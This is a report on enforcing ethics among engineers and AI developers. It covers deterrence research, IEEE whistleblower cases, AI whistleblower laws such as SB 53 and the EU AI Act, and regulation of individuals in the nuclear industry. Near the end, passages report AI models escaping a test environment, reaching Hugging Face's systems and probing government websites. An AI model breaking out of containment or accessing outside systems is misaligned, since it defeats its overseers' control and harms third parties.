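Most research on deterrence concerns crime. In a 2013 review of that research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of arrest deters people much more than the length of the sentence. A judge in Hawaii began promptly jailing people on probation for a few days every time they missed an appointment or failed a drug test. In a randomised trial of about 500 people, those under this system were less than half as likely as the others to be arrested again within a year. A later trial in four other states found no clear reduction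 in arrests.

If professionals respond the same way, medical boards would gain more from finding more breaches than from imposing harsher penalties. The same isn't true of ACM or IEEE, because their penalties affect most members so little that even certain detection would hardly matter.

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined three decades of research on unethical choices at work. Having a company code made no detectable difference once they controlled for other factors, but employees whose companies enforced their codes made fewer unethical choices. This is the most direct evidence that enforcement matters, though it is mostly correlational, and companies that enforce their codes may hire more honest people. The codes also belonged to employers, who can dismiss people who break them.

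It is harder to tell whether discipline reforms people. Grant and Alfred (2007) followed American doctors who received a medium or severe penalty between 1994 and 1998. About one in five received another between 1999 and 2002, compared with under 1% of doctors who had no earlier penalty. In the Canadian discipline cases, at most 119 of the 780 doctors, or 15%, appeared more than once.

In these figures, a past penalty is a strong warning sign of further offences, but that does not mean penalties fail. Some of the American doctors might have reoffended even more often without one, and boards watch disciplined doctors more closely, so they may catch more of their offences. Revocation also prevents repeat offences, even if it does not change the doctor's character.

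### Whether reading a code changes decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code guides decisions as ACM intends. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American software developers with at least five years' experience.

Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. For each of the same 11 situations, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers took most of the situations from questions that programmers had posted online, and preferred those on which people in a pilot study had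 disagreed. They based one situation on the Volkswagen emissions software and another on an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) chose to write software that would evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 in the control group (38%). In the Waymo case, 5 of the 49 who saw the code chose to download the data to a personal drive, compared with 6 of the 56 in the control group. The result for students was the same when the researchers left out the two who had barely looked at the code.

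The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the Volkswagen case, the results for professionals are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in the share who would cheat to a 24-point rise. McNamara and colleagues also relied on what people said they would do, and offered them only two actions where a real developer would have several. The control group also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general appeal to ethics.

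More importantly for enforcement, nobody in the experiment faced a penalty for breaking the code. The experiment is good evidence that handing a developer the ACM code once does little, but it didn't test the effect of an enforced code. No replication appears to have been published. Earlier experiments and surveys in other fields had mixed results. Six found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and two found no significant effect.

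More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories chose to write the cheating software. Of the other 44, 12 did. The researchers suggest teaching developers to connect their decisions with notorious cases. This is plausible, but the students who followed the news may have been more careful to begin with.

Others have looked for something better than a code. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) cites the experiment in arguing for ethical deliberation during development. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied five student projects whose design requirements included using a step-by-step method for ethical decisions. The students showed more responsibility, even though they used the method only because they had to. Five student projects can't establish much, but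 they suggest that a required procedure may change behaviour where a code does not.

### The three BART engineers

IEEE began protecting members because of a case at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the San Francisco region's rail network. Stephen Unger, a Columbia University computer scientist who led the effort within IEEE, has told the story of the engineers involved, Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang.

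Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, began warning his managers in 1969 that nobody was properly supervising the contractor building the automatic train control. He predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours once the whole system was running. Blankenzee, a programmer, sent similar memos, and his managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer, worried about how BART supervised the installation and testing of equipment. In late 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a BART director, who later told the press. The board voted heavily to support management. In March 1972 BART told the three to resign, and dismissed them without written reasons when they refused.

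The California Society of Professional Engineers, to which Bruder belonged, investigated and concluded that the three had acted in the public interest. It considered going to court for them but never did. In October 1972, three weeks after the first trains began carrying passengers, the control system failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people. A state investigation and a panel of independent engineers broadly confirmed the warnings.

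The engineers sued for $885,000 (Friedlander, 1974, *Professional practices/ethics*). On 9 January 1975 IEEE filed an amicus curiae brief, a legal argument from an organisation that is not a party to the case. IEEE took no position on what had happened at BART, but argued that an engineer's contract includes an implied duty to protect public safety, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for "bona fide efforts to conform to recognized ethics of his profession" breaks the contract.

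BART settled soon afterwards, reportedly for $75,000, about 8% of the claim. Elden, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, credits the brief with the settlement. The timing supports him, but Unger gives other reasons why the engineers accepted so little. They were short of money and unsure of winning, and they had falsely denied to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. The settlement came almost three years after they lost their jobs, and it meant no court ruled on IEEE's argument.

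New Jersey's supreme court considered a similar question in 1980, in the case of Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company. She had opposed testing a medicine containing saccharin on children, and resigned after the company took her off the project. The court accepted that a professional code of ethics could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but ruled against Pierce because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. Broad principles therefore give little protection to someone who refuses, for much the same reason that they are a weak basis for discipline.

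### Virginia Edgerton and Salvador Castro

In 1978 IEEE created the Member Conduct Committee, which could discipline members for breaking its code of ethics and recommend help for members who suffered for following it. Under the policy on an IEEE committee page, members in jeopardy "may be offered assistance" if the board of directors or its representative considers it warranted, so members were not entitled to help.

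Virginia Edgerton, who worked on computer systems in New York, was the first person to receive IEEE's support. She wrote a memo warning that a program she was responsible for might slow the system that sent police cars to emergencies, and she lost her job. IEEE's committee on the social effects of technology investigated, and the Member Conduct Committee reached similar conclusions. IEEE supported her mainly by allowing both reports to be published, and ETHW records no further action by the Member Conduct Committee. She also received the IEEE award for public service that the BART engineers had won the year before.

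The committee then did very little for 18 years. According to Unger's 1999 essay on its history, it used its disciplinary power once in that time. If IEEE averaged 250,000 members, that is about 0.0002 penalties per 1,000 members a year, thousands of times lower than the rate for American doctors.

The quiet period ended with the case of Salvador Castro, a senior engineer. According to Unger's *Salvador Castro*, he found in late 1995 that an infant respirator had a misplaced relief valve, which could expose a baby to dangerous lung pressure. The fault would have been easy to correct, but his employer refused to do so and dismissed him, and he reported the design to the Food and Drug Administration. He then contacted IEEE, where a member with medical engineering experience agreed that it was dangerous. IEEE's directors voted to support him and to enter his case once it reached court. An IEEE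 page written in or after 2003 still listed the BART brief as the only one IEEE had ever filed.

### IEEE's ethics hotline

Castro reached IEEE through an ethics hotline that opened in August 1996. Volunteers answered questions, mostly by email, and did not give legal advice or speak for IEEE. They received one or two inquiries a week in the year the hotline ran. Unger, who answered many of them, describes an engineer whose managers told him to falsify tests on computer chips to cheat the supplier. A hospital's software engineer reported plans to cut back testing of an intensive-care monitoring system because the work was late.

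Unger (1999), in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases*, acknowledges that IEEE had not carefully investigated most of the cases and did not know how most of them ended. He suspects that few members had heard of IEEE's ethics hotline. The American accountants' institute, with about as many members, received over 7,000 calls a year to its own hotline, which supports his suspicion.

IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline in August 1997 on the advice of its insurance committee, which considered it too risky. Unger reports the reasons as he heard them from the other side:

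- IEEE's lawyers feared lawsuits arising from the advice.
- The treasurer said that the insurance on offer was unsatisfactory, without explaining why.
- One vice president doubted that the ethics committee's bylaw allowed a hotline, although the board that passed the bylaw had also approved the hotline.

A separate plan to support engineers from a fund of voluntary donations stalled over IEEE's tax exemption. A lawyer advised asking the tax authority for a ruling first, but IEEE worried that the request might prompt a wider inspection of its taxes.

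Unger's answers to the insurance and legal objections to IEEE's hotline are fairly strong. IEEE's task force obtained a quote of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of insurance and recommended reopening it. The executive committee rejected the recommendation in early 1998 and refused to release the report. The accountants' institute, the American Association of University Professors and the American Civil Liberties Union all told Unger that callers to similar services had never sued them. The accountants' record is less reassuring because many of their callers probably wanted a rule explained, while some of IEEE's were accusing an employer. The professors' association is a closer match because it had advised people about disputes at work for decades.

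IEEE's role was also in dispute. Wally Read, a former IEEE president, told the Member Conduct Committee in 1998 that IEEE should stay out of ethical disputes between engineers and employers. There is a reasonable case for his view, since IEEE's members include managers as well as the engineers who accuse them, and IEEE cannot compel a company to hand over documents. The BART engineers' false denial also shows that a sympathetic member may not have told the whole truth. But IEEE had avoided that problem in 1975 by arguing only about the legal principle.

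In 2005 the board made Read's position a formal rule that the ethics committee "shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes". Elden (2015) reports in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* that a senior staff manager told him this covered ethical disputes as well as union matters. He suspects that directors may have wanted to protect employers.

IEEE's reasons for closing the services are known mainly through Unger and Elden, who ran or advised them. Elden's campaign group said in IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that the editors of IEEE's own publications had found no published justification since 1998. IEEE's president at the time referred the rule to a committee, but Elden wrote in a later article that the services were still closed more than 20 years on. IEEE now takes the same approach by refusing reports about employers. Its code still asked individual members to support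 colleagues in following it.

### Penalties without protection, and protection without penalties

A heavy penalty can make an employee refuse even if nobody protects her. If the infusion pump programmer needed a licence worth $1.5 million and had a 5% chance of losing it, obeying would cost her $75,000 on average, five times the cost of refusing. She would still risk her job to protect patients. Her refusal would keep the pump from shipping only if her manager could not find a replacement. Where every possible replacement also needs a licence, as in medicine, the manager gains little by dismissing her. Under the industrial exemption, the manager can give the work to someone without a licence.

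Penalties also give people who have already obeyed an improper order a reason to keep quiet. Volkswagen's software engineers raised objections to the emissions software with managers but did not report it to the authorities, according to McNamara and colleagues. Once the software was on the road, an engineer who reported it might have been confessing to a crime. Leniency for people who come forward early would reduce this problem.

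Protection without penalties helps people who already want to refuse, but it would not have changed the minds of professionals in the experiment who saw nothing wrong with evading a test. IEEE's help also came too late for the BART engineers, Edgerton and Castro, who had all lost their jobs by then, as Elden points out. Unger thinks that an early, quiet inquiry from a large organisation would often do more, because an employer would find it harder to ignore the engineer.

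Legal protection can lower the cost of refusing, and some whistleblower laws now cover staff at AI companies. If a law cut the programmer's chance of dismissal from 20% to 5% and compensated her for half of any loss, refusing would cost her $1,875 on average instead of $15,000. Obeying would still be cheaper, because ACM's penalty would cost her about $10, but the difference would be small enough that many people would follow their conscience.

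The two measures work better together because protection reduces the penalty needed. With a 5% chance of a penalty and no protection, refusing would make financial sense for the programmer only if the penalty cost her more than $300,000, or two years' pay at $150,000 a year. With protection, a penalty above $37,500 would be enough, about what she would lose in a three-month suspension.

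## What AI developers owe individually today around dangerous capabilities

An AI developer who discovers that a model could help someone make a biological weapon generally has no legal duty to tell anyone. In Europe and the United States, the rules on dangerous capabilities bind AI companies, which pay any fine for a breach. Some of these rules protect staff who choose to report a danger, but they don't cover many of the people who might know of one.

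### Whom the rules bind

| Rules | Who must follow them | Duty on a named person | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that provide general-purpose models | None on staff | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Companies that sign it | The company assigns responsibilities to managers | None of its own |
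| California's SB 53 | Companies that train the largest models | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Companies that train the largest models | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | None | None |
| Company safety frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | Sometimes a named officer | Internal discipline; in California, a fine on the company |

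The EU AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider". The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In practice the provider is always a company, because no individual could afford to train a model on that scale. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

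The closest thing to mandatory reporting in the EU AI Act applies to the representative that a provider based outside the EU must appoint inside it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must give up the role and immediately tell the AI Office why. But the representative mostly sees what the company chooses to show it. The people who test the model would learn of a danger much earlier, and they have no such duty.

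The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025 to give companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to divide responsibility for systemic risks clearly within the company, including among top managers. One executive may therefore be responsible for biological risk, but they answer to the company, and the AI Office can't fine them personally.

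California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of that risk and the results. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

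SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed ways a model could contribute to such an incident.

The law also requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But most qualifying events involve actual harm, so the deadline doesn't apply when a company discovers in testing that its model can help with a weapon. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists late amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine.

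New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and the department can also make rules under it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department mainly supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience of inspecting companies than an emergency-services office does.

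### The White House accord and company frameworks

The six people who signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 signed for their companies and took on no personal duties. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The accord's text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

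The accord had no dates until the White House published some in December, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

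Trump called the AI developers' safety accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, so a company that publicly promised to hire an auditor and didn't might still have to answer to it. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

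Companies' own safety frameworks come closest to giving a duty to a named person. Anthropic's framework, for example, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which co-founder Jared Kaplan took over in 2024. An employee who ignores a framework risks dismissal, as with any company policy. Under SB 53, a large company that doesn't follow its own framework can now be fined. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

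In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The laws cover only outsiders, so a tester employed by an AI company still needs neither a certificate nor a registration.

### Protection for staff who report a danger

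SB 53 forbids companies from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists, and can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

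Once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also order the company to suspend the dismissal while the case continues. Despite its critical title, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) praises the internal reporting channel and the requirement to tell staff their rights.

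The law's main weakness is its definition of a covered employee, who must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for biological-weapons risks probably qualifies, but a programmer on another team who reads the test results probably doesn't. That programmer could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but not to report a danger that breaks no rule. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill, which matters because AI companies often hire outside specialists to test for biological and cyber risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

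European law covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. They can go straight to the authorities, but can go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The report must concern a breach of EU law, and a model's ability to help with a weapon is not in itself a breach.

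The code of practice fills part of this gap, since its signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Neither measure is likely to help an employee in San Francisco who writes to the AI Office. If the company fires her, she will probably have to rely on California law, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

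No federal law in the United States protects AI staff specifically. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe three proposals:

- Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety.
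- In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors.
- A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower provisions.

The defence bill is the most likely route because Congress passes one every year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), so the amendment was not yet law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September, Lau and colleagues report.

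Grassley's bill would be broader than SB 53. SB 53 protects warnings about danger only when the risk reaches the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, but it also protects reports of a violation, however small the likely harm, which Sayidali and colleagues leave out of their description. An employee who knows that the company's published safety report is false may therefore be better protected than one who only knows that the model is dangerous.

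New York is the exception among the states because its general whistleblower law already protects workers who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken the law.

### A finding removed from a safety report

Suppose a tester at a large AI company in California finds that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, well beyond what anyone could find online. She records this in the draft safety report. Her manager deletes the finding, and the company releases the model with a report that describes the biological risk as low.

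The company has probably broken SB 53. It left a result out of the required summary and made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If its framework required extra safeguards for a model like this, the company also failed to follow it. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court treated these as three violations. If the company also sells the model in Europe and has revenue of $10 billion, the European Commission could fine it up to $300 million.

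The company could lawfully have kept the details out of the report. SB 53 allows it to redact information to protect public safety, and a description of how a model helps with a weapon is an obvious candidate. But the company must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years, whereas readers of the published report would not know that the manager had deleted anything.

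The manager has broken no rule in SB 53, because its fines apply only to large companies. The company could dismiss him, though it may have wanted the deletion. If he knowingly used the altered report to mislead a federal agency, he could be prosecuted for making a materially false statement to the US government, which carries up to five years in prison. That risk would be serious if the company had given the report to federal officials who were testing the model, but it would probably not arise if the company had only posted the report online.

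Even the case against the company is uncertain. The manager might say that the test was badly designed, or that a biologist he consulted thought the model's answers useless. Experts disagree about how much a model's help would matter to someone trying to make a weapon, and SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects honest disagreement. An investigator would need to obtain messages written at the time to see whether he was concerned about the test or about the release date. In September 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times used company emails to report that OpenAI staff had warned of poor oversight of model testing and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases.

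The tester breaks no law if she accepts the deletion and says nothing. A California lawyer who knew that a colleague had done something comparably dishonest would have to report it. The tester can report the deletion through the company's anonymous channel or to the Attorney General, who can demand documents and sue the company. SB 53 should protect her in both cases, but it would not if she were a contractor.

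Her report might never become public, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. The Attorney General will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, which will at least show whether anyone reports under the law.

### The same case before a professional body

If the manager belongs to ACM, the case against him under its code of ethics is much clearer than the one against the infusion pump programmer. Under the code, members should be honest and fully disclose a system's capabilities and potential problems to the appropriate parties. Deleting a true finding from a safety report directly violates that principle, and an investigator could prove the deletion without showing that the model had harmed anyone. If the tester is a member, she could be in breach too, because the code obliges members to report signs of risk that might lead to harm.

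Getting the case to ACM would be hard. Anyone could complain, but only a few people know about the deletion. SB 53 doesn't list professional societies among the bodies an employee can safely tell, so a tester who sent ACM the draft report could lose her job. ACM could also decline the complaint because the Attorney General has a stronger interest in it, and expulsion wouldn't remove the manager from his job.

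IEEE would probably turn the complaint away, since it accepts reports only about its own activities. An engineering board would have no authority over a manager without a licence.

If a company lawyer knew what the manager had done and approved the report anyway, a state bar could discipline the lawyer for dishonesty and, in a serious enough case, seek disbarment. Although the lawyer might well know less about biology than anyone else who handled the report, no one else could lose the right to practise a profession over it.

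No professional body is known to have disciplined an AI developer over the danger of a model. ACM's ban on the professor whose students submitted AI-generated citations concerned the writing of a paper. Because of confidentiality, ACM could have handled a case about a dangerous model privately, but this seems unlikely. ACM investigates only a few code complaints a year, and an insider would have had to risk their career to bring one.

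Lawsuits have also targeted companies. In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A legal advocacy group and a law firm then filed a class action against OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, according to Duball. The people who designed and supervised the test are not defendants.

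### Speaking out and resigning

Without a duty to report or much protection for doing so, AI developers who thought their employers were acting dangerously have mostly gone public or left. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, far more than a few months' pay. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, Sayidali and colleagues report.

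In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. SB 53 later granted part of the second request, but staff still lack protection for going public.

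Retaliatory dismissal can also be very hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53's favourable rules of proof had just taken effect, but they probably wouldn't have helped her, because concerns like hers fall far outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

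Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so he might not have been a covered employee under SB 53. Even if he had been, the law would not have protected his public post.

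The companies' replies were more substantial than in 2024. Days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would match the commitment. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but did not promise the same. On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

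It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. In the same month, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites, and that alone might have forced a response. The restraint on releases was also brief. By 17 November the research group Epoch AI was comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its main rival in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Slowing down together also carries a legal risk. Four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies' pledges broke antitrust law.

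David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). The person in Robinson's old job would be the most likely to notice a finding missing from the reports. His resignation shows that someone in that position can conclude that leaving is the best option available, but it is not evidence that OpenAI removed a finding.

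On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the machine-learning methods behind current AI, told others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He had endorsed the 2024 letter, which tried to make it safer to speak up inside the companies, so his position seems to have hardened. Companies compete fiercely for skilled researchers, so mass departures would probably worry them more than a $1 million fine.

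The drawback is that enforcement currently depends almost entirely on insiders. In the invented case, the Attorney General would learn of the deleted finding only if the tester stayed long enough to make it and then reported it. If she had followed Bengio's advice and left a month earlier, a less careful tester might have missed the danger.

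## How nuclear power, banking and securities regulate individuals inside companies

People in nuclear power, banking and securities work for large companies, as people who build AI do. In all three industries a regulator can ban an individual employee, licensed or not. American nuclear regulators seldom do so, and British bank regulators almost never do. The American securities industry bars or suspends people about half as often as medical boards take serious action against doctors.

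| | US nuclear power | UK banking | US securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Reactor operators | Senior managers; employers certify many others | Anyone who sells securities for a firm |
| Main duty | Follow the licence; for all staff, no deliberate misconduct | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in one's own area | Follow the industry's conduct rules |
| Who investigates | Federal criminal investigators | Two financial regulators | An industry-funded body |
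| Recent penalties | 12 formal notices and no bans in 2025 | Three well-documented cases since 2016 | Roughly 0.6 bars and suspensions per 1,000 people in 2025 (estimate) |

### Licensed operators at American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the companies that run reactors and the people who operate the controls. To keep a licence active, an operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, take part in drug and alcohol testing, and stay sober on duty. The licence covers a particular plant and ends when the operator leaves the company. A dismissed operator therefore has to qualify again elsewhere, whereas a dismissed doctor keeps the licence and can look for another hospital, so operators have more to lose by falling out with an employer.

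The NRC took 14 formal actions against individuals in 2024, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. Thirteen were notices of violation, which are public and name the person but carry no fine. The NRC sent seven of them on one day to operators who had broken the licence condition on recent shift work. The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions*, last updated on 8 December 2025, lists 12 notices and no bans. At least eight went to current or former operators, one of whom had worked under the influence of alcohol.

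If the country has about 4,000 licensed operators, or a little over 40 per reactor, eight or nine notices a year is about two per 1,000. The number of operators is a rough assumption. The resulting rate is close to the rate of public discipline for American lawyers, but the NRC's notices are much milder than most lawyers' penalties, and neither year's list includes an operator whom the NRC banned.

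The NRC stations inspectors at every nuclear plant and finds most violations through inspections and investigations, so it does not depend on complaints the way a medical board does.

### The rule against deliberate misconduct

Most people at a nuclear plant hold no licence, but a rule the NRC adopted in 1991 and widened in 1998 also applies to them. The eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* covers employees of the licensed company, its contractors and subcontractors, and their employees. They may not deliberately do anything that puts the company in breach of NRC requirements, or that would have done so if nobody had caught it. They also may not deliberately give the NRC or the company information they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in an important respect.

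The rule also treats knowingly breaking the company's own procedures as misconduct. In March 2025 the NRC cited a former operator at an Arkansas plant who had visited non-work websites hundreds of times while on watch, against plant procedure. The same month it cited a hospital's former radiation safety officer for putting false survey results in a report on a contamination spill.

The rule also lets the NRC punish the person who gave the order. In 2024 a manager at an inspection firm deliberately told a radiographer to work without a second qualified person present, and the NRC banned him from the industry for three years. It also sent a notice under the same safety rule to another person, probably the radiographer. Two former employees of Mistras, a contractor, had falsified calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants. The NRC took no further action against them because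 a criminal court had already barred one for two years and the other for five.

Federal criminal investigators handle these cases. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* says they average nearly 20 years of experience in federal law enforcement. In the year to September 2025 they closed 62 investigations, each within 12 months. Of those, 25 were about retaliation against people who had raised safety concerns, 27 about general rule-breaking, and ten about false statements.

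Investigators often fail to prove intent. In 2024 they substantiated wilful wrongdoing in nine cases and failed to substantiate it in 41. The substantiated share is still higher than in most complaint systems, though these cases had already passed screening.

Individuals receive about a sixth of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) more serious enforcement actions. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 such actions in 2025 against companies and individuals together. Proposed fines totaled $203,400, none of them against reactor companies. For a company that owns a reactor, such a fine probably matters much less than a possible shutdown.

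### The Davis-Besse reactor

In the summer of 2001 the NRC asked the operators of 69 reactors about cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor. Such cracks could grow until the reactor lost its coolant. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary wanted to run its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to the end of its fuel cycle without stopping for a special inspection. It told the NRC that past inspections had been adequate, but deposits of boric acid had hidden much of the reactor's lid from the inspectors. The NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the lid's carbon steel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant.

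FirstEnergy paid $28 million, and prosecutors charged three men with misleading the NRC, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*. One of them, engineering manager David Geisen, had written captions for photographs of the lid that misrepresented how much an inspector could see. The Justice Department announced that a jury had convicted him in 2007 on three of five counts and acquitted Rodney Cook, a contractor. Another jury convicted the third man, an engineer named Andrew Siemaszko, in 2008.

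Geisen's sentence was light. The Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) lists four months' home confinement, 200 hours of community service, a $7,500 fine, and three years' probation, during which he could not work for any company with an NRC licence.

The NRC's staff had already barred Geisen from nuclear work for five years, with immediate effect, in January 2006. The staff wanted to postpone his hearing until the criminal case was over, but the commissioners refused, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006). In August 2009 a majority of the NRC's licensing board, a panel of administrative judges, set the ban aside, and the commissioners upheld that decision a year later. Six weeks before the commissioners ruled, a federal appeals court had upheld his conviction in *United States v. Geisen* (2010).

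A jury found Geisen guilty under the criminal standard of proof, but the NRC's own judges cleared him under a lower one. The jury could convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, while the misconduct rule required proof that he knew it. A manager who signs what his staff give him and deliberately avoids asking questions may therefore escape this rule.

Geisen had served more than three and a half years of his ban by the time the board ruled that it was unjustified. He asked for over $250,000 in legal fees, and the board refused, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2011). His former employer had agreed to cover his legal costs, but few people accused before a medical board or ACM could expect such help.

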